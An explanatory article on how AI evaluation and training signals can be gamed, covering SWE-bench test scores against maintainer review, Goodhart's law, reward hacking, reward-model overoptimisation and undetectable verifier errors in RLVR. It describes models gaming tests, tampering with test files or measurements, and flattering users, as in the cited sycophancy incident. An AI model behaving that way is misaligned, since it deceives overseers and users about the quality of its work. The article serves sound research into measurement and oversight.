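# Trusted supervision for AI evaluation when the measure can be gamed

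## Why human labels are sometimes not enough

Developers of AI systems have usually asked people to judge whether the systems' work is good. A person reads an answer, compares two summaries or marks the tumour in a scan, and records a judgement, called a label or an annotation. A label is one kind of *supervision signal*, which is any label, score or reward used to judge or train an AI system. Other kinds include software test results, grades from a second AI model and readings from laboratory instruments.

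A supervision signal can be used to evaluate a system or to train it. Evaluators report the signal as a result, for instance that the system solved 60% of a set of problems, while training uses it to change the system so that it scores higher next time. An error in the signal misleads readers of the evaluation, and a system trained on that signal can learn the error as a habit.

Evaluators want *ground truth*, which is whether the outcome people care about occurred, but they seldom have it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if ground truth were available for every item, nobody would need to annotate anything. So evaluators use human labels and other *proxies*, which are measures used in place of ground truth because they are cheaper or quicker to get.

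### From a bug to a decision

An AI system might write a patch, a small change to a program's code, to fix a bug that a user has reported. The desired outcome is that the bug is gone, nothing else breaks, and the programmers who maintain the code find the change acceptable. The measurement is a set of automated tests that an evaluator runs on the patched program to check for that outcome. The tests produce a score, which is pass or fail for one patch and a percentage for a few hundred. Someone then uses the score to make a decision, such as whether to merge the patch into the program, release the model, or reward it in training.

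SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard benchmark for AI coding, works this way. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes it as 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The evaluator gives the model the bug report and the code from before the fix, applies the model's patch, and then runs both the tests that failed because of the bug and the tests that already passed and should still pass.

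METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared this score with the decision. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI patches from three of the twelve projects. Most of the patches had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Averaged over five models, the test score was about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some of the rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke existing code or did not fix the bug.

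The study covered 95 of the 500 problems and no model newer than late 2025. Each model got a single attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human programmer would, so METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. But anyone who took a score of 60% to mean that 60% of the patches were ready to merge would have been badly wrong.

### How a score becomes behaviour

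In training, the score not only informs decisions but also changes the model. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses what to do in a given situation. A language model's actions are pieces of text, so its policy is the probability that it will produce each possible response to a given prompt. A *reward* is a number that rates a response. *Reinforcement learning* is a branch of machine learning that uses rewards to adjust a policy. The developer has the model write several responses to a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, repeating the process many times.

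Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the goal as the highest expected reward. If x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π produces, and r the reward, then training looks for the π with the largest value of

E[ r(x, y) ],

the average reward over prompts and responses. Ground truth appears nowhere in that expression. It has an influence only so far as r happens to track it. Suppose the model writes eight patches for one bug and two of them pass the tests. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and the update favours whatever the two did, whether they repaired the fault or hit on some shortcut past the tests.

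Many tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, have no test to run. For these, developers often use a *reward model*. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the reward model to predict those preferences. It can then score far more responses than any group of people could read. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses that score as r. This reward is two steps away from the outcome, because it is a prediction of a preference, and the preference is itself a proxy. In a book on the technique, Lambert calls the signal "at best a proxy objective".

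How much this distance matters depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly a procedure selects outputs or models for scoring well. Scoring one patch and recording the result applies almost none. Keeping the best of a hundred patches applies some, and a long run of reinforcement learning usually applies much more.

### Where labelling breaks down

People's judgement is a decent proxy for ordinary tasks. It fails in four kinds of case, and one task can fall under several.

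Raters may lack the expertise to judge what they are shown. A patch to a statistics library can look tidy and still compute the wrong thing, and a rater who does not know the statistics will approve it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) describes an experiment in which people struggled to tell correct code from flawed code by reading it, without running it or writing tests. A second model that pointed out possible bugs seemed to help them a little, but the difference was within the noise. Evaluators usually respond by hiring better experts, but Leike worries that at some point there will be nobody more knowledgeable left to hire. Raters could instead reject whatever they do not understand. Cotra, in a call for research proposals written in the GPT-3 era, argues that this would make the system much less useful than it could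 have been and likely to lose out to rivals with laxer training.

Even where experts exist, their time may cost too much. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, mention a project in which experienced neurologists spent hours marking regions on images of brain slices to train an algorithm. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid experts $50 per review of a short research project, and a review took 52.5 minutes on average. At that rate, scoring 100,000 outputs would take 87,500 hours and cost $5 million.

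Sometimes the text a reviewer reads doesn't contain the answer. Even someone skilled at reading code can't always tell whether a patch will bring down a server six months from now under heavy load. Si and colleagues measured how far judgments based on reading can go wrong. Expert reviewers had earlier read research proposals and rated how well they expected each idea to work. Ideas from a language model averaged 6.00 out of 10, and ideas from human researchers averaged 4.83. The team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out, which took about 103 hours per person. New reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, rated the results. The average fell to 4.13 for the model's ideas and only to 4.78 for the human ones.

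The difference between the two drops is statistically significant. The final difference between human and machine ideas is not significant when each idea counts once, so the experiment leaves open whose ideas were better. It does show that the experts first favoured the machine's proposals for reasons that did not hold up when the ideas were tested. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may propose better research, but that would not make proposals easier to judge by reading. Testing the ideas cost $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each researcher, or roughly $2,700 an idea before computing costs.

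Finally, raters may prefer an output because it pleases them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT. Among the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update did well in OpenAI's prepared evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within days the company began to withdraw it because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this and that the clicks had probably made it worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also looked at these clicks in its user trials, so it was testing the model partly on the same kind of approval it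 had trained the model to earn.

A model can win raters over without flattering them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, finds that people who check a machine's suggestion tend to confirm it if it is plausible, because disagreeing takes more work. Training can make this problem worse. Leike reports that people became less able to judge a model's solutions to school mathematics problems as the model was trained for correctness alone.

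### Error, bias, gaming and tampering

When labels fail, evaluators can add an *auxiliary measurement*, which is a test, experiment or instrument that supplements reading and labelling. The tests on the patch are an example. These measurements also go wrong, in ways that call for different remedies.

The most familiar problem with human labels is random error. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged long ago, and they accepted 68% of them. Some of the rejections may reflect more than noise, since standards change over the years and the reviewers worked without their usual automated checks. But METR found that the rejected patches were often close to acceptable, so the decisions depended a good deal on individual taste. Having more reviewers judge each patch would average out much of that variation.

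Averaging does not reduce systematic bias, which is error in the same direction every time. Tests that do not check style, for example, will pass an unreadable patch however often they are run. OpenAI notes that tests written for one specific change can also be too strict for judging other valid fixes. In measurement theory, a measure is *reliable* if it gives the same result on repetition, and *valid* if the result is correct. Annotation teams mostly check whether their annotators agree, which is evidence only of reliability. Harvey and colleagues argue that teams often mistake agreement for validity, although annotators who misread the instructions in the same way will also agree. Drawing on 132 publications and ten interviews, they trace bad annotations to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. A more careful annotator can avoid errors,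 but care will not fix an ambiguous instruction or a question that the data cannot answer.

*Gaming* means raising the score on a measure without achieving the outcome it stands for. For example, a patch might recognise the exact inputs in the tests and return the expected answers, without fixing the bug for any other input. Gaming is usually called *reward hacking* when the measure is the reward in training or a score the model has been told to achieve. *Measurement tampering* is gaming by interfering with the measurements themselves, so that they show a success that did not happen. In the software example, the patch would rewrite the test file or the script that counts the passes. A standard example is a thief who takes a diamond from a vault and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. Cotra makes the same distinction with a system told to maximise a company's profits. It could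 steal money, which does raise profits, or manipulate the bookkeepers into recording profits that do not exist. This argument rests on imagined cases rather than measurements, but it explains why better instruments alone may not be enough, because a sufficiently capable system can tamper with them.

Gaming and tampering grow as a system gets better at scoring well, but random error and bias don't, because they belong to the measure. A reviewer's mood varies just as much when a better programmer submits the patch, and tests that ignore style ignore it in every patch. A system has to discover how to game or tamper, for example by writing a line that recognises the test inputs or finding that it can write to the test file. A stronger search makes these discoveries more often, and training rewards each one. The categories do overlap. Gaming usually exploits an existing bias that did little harm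 when nobody was optimising against the measure. Anyone who keeps the best of a hundred noisy scores will also tend to keep a lucky one, although an independent second reading exposes the luck.

It is hard to say whether the gap between tests and maintainers is widening in practice. METR estimates that it grew by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, but the trend is no longer significant if the sample includes only the leading model of each period. METR also did not try to establish how much of the gap, if any, was due to gaming.

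### Whether there is a ground truth to miss

All of this assumes that there is a truth for the measure to depart from. In machine learning, "ground truth" commonly refers to a dataset of reference answers, and Högberg and colleagues argue that every such dataset is a human construction. The answers depend on which instrument, categories and experts people chose. One of their examples is a well-known dataset that labels mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous". Its makers grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones and kept no record of which they were, and researchers have treated the two labels as the truth ever since.

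Munir and colleagues argue that raters who disagree over whether a remark is hateful may be drawing on different experience. In one line of research, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. A majority vote treats the minority's answer as an error. If the disagreement does reflect experience, some of what the previous paragraphs called random error is information.

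The objection holds for many labels, but it does not make all measures equal, and Högberg and colleagues do not claim that it does. They propose the term "situated reliability" for the idea that a measure is reliable in a particular context. In a study they cite, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. A new model trained on the same pixels, grouped into 5 broader classes, reached 92%. Neither set of labels is right in the abstract, but people choosing a landing site for a rover know which distinctions they need. The 5-class model is the better tool for them unless its classes group safe ground with dangerous ground, in which case its 92% accuracy is useless to them.

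The same holds for the patch. Reasonable maintainers differ on whether its style is acceptable, since that depends on a project's conventions, but those conventions don't affect whether the program still crashes on the input in the bug report. Once people have stated what they want the measure for, they can ask how often it will mislead them for that purpose. A patch that rewrites its own test file defeats the purpose of the tests, however people define it. People can often spot a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tree that an annotator has labelled as a strawberry, where people can tell that the label is wrong even if they can't name the tree.

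## How optimisation weakens a measure

A set of software tests may separate good patches from bad ones well enough when programmers write the patches as they normally would, but do much worse on patches from a model trained for weeks to pass those tests. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it "for control purposes". Most people now quote a shorter version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version explains why this happens or how much optimisation it takes.

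### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, the options with the highest scores tend to have large errors as well as high goal values. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player.

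In *extremal* Goodhart, selection leads to cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a rule that links its readings to damage in ordinary weather will fail in a storm. Similarly, a short running time is often a sign of good code among ordinary programs, but selecting the fastest possible program leads to one that skips the work.

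*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy directly and the goal doesn't change with it. Careful programmers tend to write many tests, so the number of tests is some evidence of code quality. But if a developer instructs a model to write more tests, the code won't necessarily improve.

In the last mechanism, *adversarial* Goodhart, another party with different aims reacts to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

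Noise and extreme cases cause trouble as soon as anyone selects by score, even if nothing else reacts to the measure. In most gaming by AI systems, the model acts more like the breeders in the cobra story, although it need not intend to cheat. Their paper also describes a counterpart to measurement tampering, in which a teacher simply changes the grades.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

Before asking how badly a proxy fails, one can ask whether it could fail at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made that question precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) for its expected total under the true reward. The proxy is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

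J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy score but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving its score can't lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0. The owner would prefer the two rooms, so this proxy is hackable. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It sometimes ranks one plan above another when the owner is indifferent, but it never ranks a plan above one the owner prefers.

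The two-room proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. The second scores 0.5 on average and is worth 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Because of this, if two rewards never put two policies in opposite orders, even when policies can choose actions at random, they must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The result covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it still holds among only those policies that come close to the best possible proxy score. It is directly relevant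 to language models, which sample their responses from a probability distribution. Any reward that does not rank a model's possible policies exactly as ground truth would either can be hacked or is useless because it gives every policy the same value.

The definition from Skalse and colleagues classes nearly every proxy as hackable, so it can't help a developer choose between proxies. They concede that it is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly even when training would never find the better one. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes. The robot is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank that achievement too low. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw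 reward hacking in five.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan offer a narrower definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the model before training. This excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking then occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one. It is also more useful to a developer, because it depends on whether the model writes worse patches after training than before.

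### The best of a hundred

The effect of noise alone is easy to calculate. Suppose each output has a hidden true value V and the measure adds an error E, so the score is M = V + E. V and E are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An evaluator draws 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest M.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The score M has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of V and E add up, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. For normal variables, the expected value of V given the score is

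M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)),

where Var is the variance. Here that is half of M, or about 1.77. The rest of the winning score is luck. If the evaluator measured the winner again with a fresh, independent error, the second score would average 1.77 as well.

Selection was still worthwhile, because an output picked at random has an expected value of 0. Selecting from 10,000 outputs would raise the expected value further, to about 2.72. With a noisier measure, the selected output tends to have a higher score but a lower value. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an expected score of about 5.61 and an expected value of only about 1.12.

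Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect cannot be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Both are partly right. An evaluator who knows how noisy the measure is can halve the winning score to get an honest estimate. But when every output has the same amount of noise, this correction doesn't change which output wins, so it doesn't recover the value lost by selecting on M instead of V, which is the difference between 2.51 and 1.77.

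### Errors with heavy tails

When errors are normally distributed, more selection always increases value somewhat. This result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x as x grows. A normal variable is almost never 10 standard deviations from its mean, but a heavy-tailed one may produce an extreme value every few hundred draws.

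If the error is instead equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x of at least 1, then one error in a hundred has a size above 10. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs then has an expected true value of about 0.12, compared with 2.29 under normal errors. With 10,000 outputs, the expected true value falls to about 0.04, although the winning score is typically around 85. Selecting from more outputs has made the chosen output worse on average, and roughly as good as a random pick.

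This happens because V rarely exceeds 3 or 4, so a score of 85 must come almost entirely from the error. An error that large produces a winning score even when V is average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider outputs that score above some threshold and let the threshold rise. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of those outputs falls back to the average over all outputs. If the error has light enough tails and the value has no upper limit, their expected value grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and reaches a similar conclusion. Goodhart's law is very weak when the discrepancy is normally distributed, but if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker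 tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate it. For example, a reward model may overrate long answers, and length is also related to quality. A bounded score such as pass or fail can't have a heavy tail, which rules out this form of collapse, but a policy could still game the test every time and earn full marks.

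### Where the score and the value part

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI set out to measure how far a developer can optimise against a real reward model before the results get worse. Collecting enough human preference labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model compared pairs of responses and marked the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score for its responses.

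They optimised using *best-of-n* sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling has the model write n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model, as described in the previous section.

One of the questions Gao and colleagues used was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, but averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell as n increased, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*.

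To plot the curve they needed a scale for the amount of optimisation, and they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If π₀ is the policy before optimisation and π the policy after it, then for a given prompt

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y and log is the natural logarithm. The result is 0 if the policies are identical. Suppose a model writes in rhyme 1% of the time, and after training it always writes in rhyme but is otherwise unchanged. The divergence is then log 100, or about 4.6. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence that needs no experiment to find:

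KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Gao and colleagues set d equal to the square root of the KL divergence. They fitted the gold score, measured from the level of the starting policy, with one formula for each method:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Broadly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 148.

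| n | KL | d | Gold score gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples. Going from 148 samples to 60,000 takes four hundred times as much computing and loses a third of the gain. The proxy score keeps rising, so someone who watched only that score would see no sign of the loss.

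The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training. The team kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. The formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than the other method, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again, so a given divergence does not represent the same optimisation pressure in both. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

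Independent normal noise alone can't explain the downturn, because in the example with normal errors, expected value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the initial shortfall mainly to regressional Goodhart and the later decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. A proxy model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point, and keep rewarding length well past that point.

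Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so their curves turned down less sharply. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the policy being optimised made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring about stronger models, but it rests on only two policy sizes.

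### Without a reward model, and with more data

Overoptimisation can occur even without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment algorithms*, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, adjust a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three such algorithms on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far they could move from the starting model. GPT-4 judged how often their summaries beat human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the models diverged further from the starting model, and runs with looser limits often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost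 at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three algorithms.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The evidence that the curves rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact equation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that the preference data don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two fits these comparisons as well as possible. So does a policy that gives the first two the same tiny probability and puts nearly all the rest on the third. Real prompts have an enormous number of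 unrated responses, and training can shift probability towards them without worsening the fit to the data.

If the data set the limit, a developer with more comparisons should be able to optimise further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September, work out by how much. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution, the developer learns about rewards only through M comparisons, and the policy may move at most a divergence K from where it started. The largest possible gain is then roughly proportional to

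√( min(log M, K) ).

When the budget K is below log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the developer could optimise more. Above log M, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support further gains, and extra optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The safe budget should therefore grow slowly, in proportion to log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which would double the budget and raise the attainable gain by about 41%.

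The experiments behind this used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the peak gold score followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A plain log M fitted almost as well at 0.990, so the exact form remains uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly at 0.571. When the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fits weakened, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. These fits are for the height of the peak, whereas the rule for setting the budget comes from the theory, which leaves a constant factor for developers to find by experiment.

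### What a gold model leaves out

These curves show how a proxy departs from another model's evaluations, not from ground truth. Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the standard, as did Aouad and colleagues, while Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4. Using a model instead of people made the experiments affordable and let the researchers see the "true" score of every response, which nobody can do outside a laboratory.

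At n = 30,000, the winning answer to the riddle was that a pothole lets water into its cavity and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". The gold model was supposed to be the ground truth, but it was wrong on this question, and anyone searching for high gold scores would have counted the worse answer as progress.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between labels and what people really want. They add that reward models may be correlated with one another. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate confident nonsense, the experiment won't show any decline in quality when the policy learns to produce it. True quality could then peak earlier than the gold curve suggests. How much earlier is unknown and could vary by task.

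By the team's own account, the policies in the 2022 experiments were also too weak to use adversarial strategies, and the formulas may break down for systems that can actively manipulate the proxy. The general pattern has since appeared with other models and training methods, so it is unlikely to be specific to one laboratory's set-up. But the 2022 experiments give little basis for saying where the peak lies for a current system that can run code and edit files.

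### KL penalties and ensembles

Developers commonly try to limit the damage by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀).

A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the one it started from, where the reward model was trained on similar responses and its scores are more likely to be right. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. If the result holds, a penalty helps only a developer who already knows roughly where the gold score peaks.

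The penalty can fail entirely when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, an error exceeds x in size with probability 1/x². A policy that behaves normally 99.5% of the time and otherwise produces outputs that score above 1,000 would raise its average score by about 10, almost all of it error. Its KL divergence from the starting policy would be only about 0.04, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two samples. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof does not require the error to be independent of the value.

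They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of modest size. The larger model's scores for responses from an ordinary chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for strings with unusually high scores also found nothing that a policy could exploit without a large divergence. Using the best such string 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of divergence (the unit when the logarithm is natural) and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So the catastrophic case did not seem to apply to these models, though light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. Other rewards need their own checks, including rubric-based grades from a model judge, which policies can also learn to game.

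Another remedy is to train several reward models separately, as an *ensemble*, and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. In the best-of-a-hundred example, averaging four measures with independent errors would cut the error variance to a quarter and raise the expected value of the winner from 1.77 to about 2.24. However, reward models that learn from the same data tend to share mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, averaging four measures would raise the expected value to only about 1.97, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to about 2.05.

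The published results seem consistent with this. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues, whom they cite, conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble should help most with errors that vary between reward models, and not at all with errors that come from the labels.

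Collecting fresh comparisons during training addresses part of what an ensemble misses, because raters then see the odd responses that the policy has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model trained before each, should raise the final gold score by βd log k. They assume, but did not test, that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances d add up. Even if both assumptions hold, new rounds reduce only the part of the loss that β describes. They also don't correct for problems that the raters themselves fail to notice, and the next section gives a proof that training data cannot reveal the bad outputs that a measure accepts.

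## Why a gamed measure cannot expose its own errors

A developer who trains a model to pass software tests collects data including every patch, every test result and every change to the model's parameters. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no analysis of these data, however complete, can guarantee an answer to whether the model has begun to game the tests. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic *verifier* gives each response a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing.

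### Correct, wrong but accepted, and rejected

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February 2028, and the tests try that date and a few ordinary ones. One patch corrects the leap-year rule. A second patch returns a fixed answer for that date only, so the program will crash again on 29 February 2032. A third patch leaves the crash in place. The tests accept the first two patches and reject the third.

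Moya and colleagues divide all responses in this way, into correct responses, *accepted errors* (which they call hacks) and rejected responses. An accepted error need not involve any trickery, since an honest mistake that the tests miss also counts. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If g is the probability that the model produces a correct response, and h the probability that it produces an accepted error, then the expected reward is

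p = g + h.

The expected reward is p, the probability that a response passes. Moving probability from correct responses to incorrect ones that pass leaves p unchanged, so training on this reward does not favor either kind.

The share of accepted errors among accepted responses is q = h/p. Say the tests accept 60% of a model's patches and 30% of those are wrong, so that 42% of all patches are correct. If further training raises acceptance to 70% but the wrong share to 45%, only 38.5% are correct. The reward has gone up and the work has got worse. In general, correctness is falling at any moment when

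p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because the mix of accepted responses gets worse, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses.

### When accepted errors gain ground

To find out when q grows, the paper models training as a smooth process in which the parameters move in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. In this model, two effects determine whether accepted errors become more likely relative to correct responses.

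*Hack bias* comes from rewarding accepted errors. Each rewarded response makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. When more of the accepted responses are wrong, more of this effect favours wrong responses, and it never pushes the model away from accepted errors.

*Correctness-to-hack leakage* depends on what the groups have in common. Sound patches may mention 29 February more often than failing patches, and shortcuts may mention it more often still. An update that makes the model mention that date more often would then make sound patches more likely relative to failing ones, but shortcuts even more so. Leakage can also be negative. If sound patches differ from failing ones mainly because they contain general leap-year logic, which shortcuts lack, then learning to write that logic makes shortcuts less likely.

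To write this as a formula, let G, H and N stand for correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Let s(G) be the direction in which a change to the parameters raises the logarithm of G's probability fastest, and define s(H) and s(N) in the same way. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

[s(H) − s(G)] · [s(G) − s(N)] + q ‖s(H) − s(G)‖² > 0.

The dot product is the leakage, which is positive if the two differences point in broadly the same direction. The term containing q is the hack bias.

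In the simplest case, a model can write only the three calendar patches and has a separate adjustable parameter for each. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the shortcut gains share whenever q is above one half. This means that whichever the model writes more often at the start, the sound patch or the shortcut, pulls ahead. For example, if it starts by writing the sound patch 20% of the time and the shortcut 30% of the time, q is 0.6 and the shortcut pulls ahead, while swapping those two figures puts the sound patch ahead.

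In a real model, responses share parameters, so the threshold can be anywhere. Moya and colleagues ran simulations with eight prompts and a fixed list of possible responses to each. In one comparison, every run started with two-thirds of responses accepted and 30% of the accepted ones wrong. The runs differed only in the features of the rejected responses, and this difference determined whether correctness soon began to fall, rose for a while before falling, or rose throughout the plotted results. So even a developer who knew what share of accepted responses were wrong could not predict from that share whether training would raise or lower correctness.

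### Different truths, identical records

Developers can't use the formula to detect gaming, because calculating it requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong. The training record doesn't provide that information, because the verifier's verdicts are its only evidence of correctness. This is true even though Moya and colleagues define the record broadly, to include the prompts, responses, verdicts, parameters, probabilities and gradients, along with anything a developer could compute from them.

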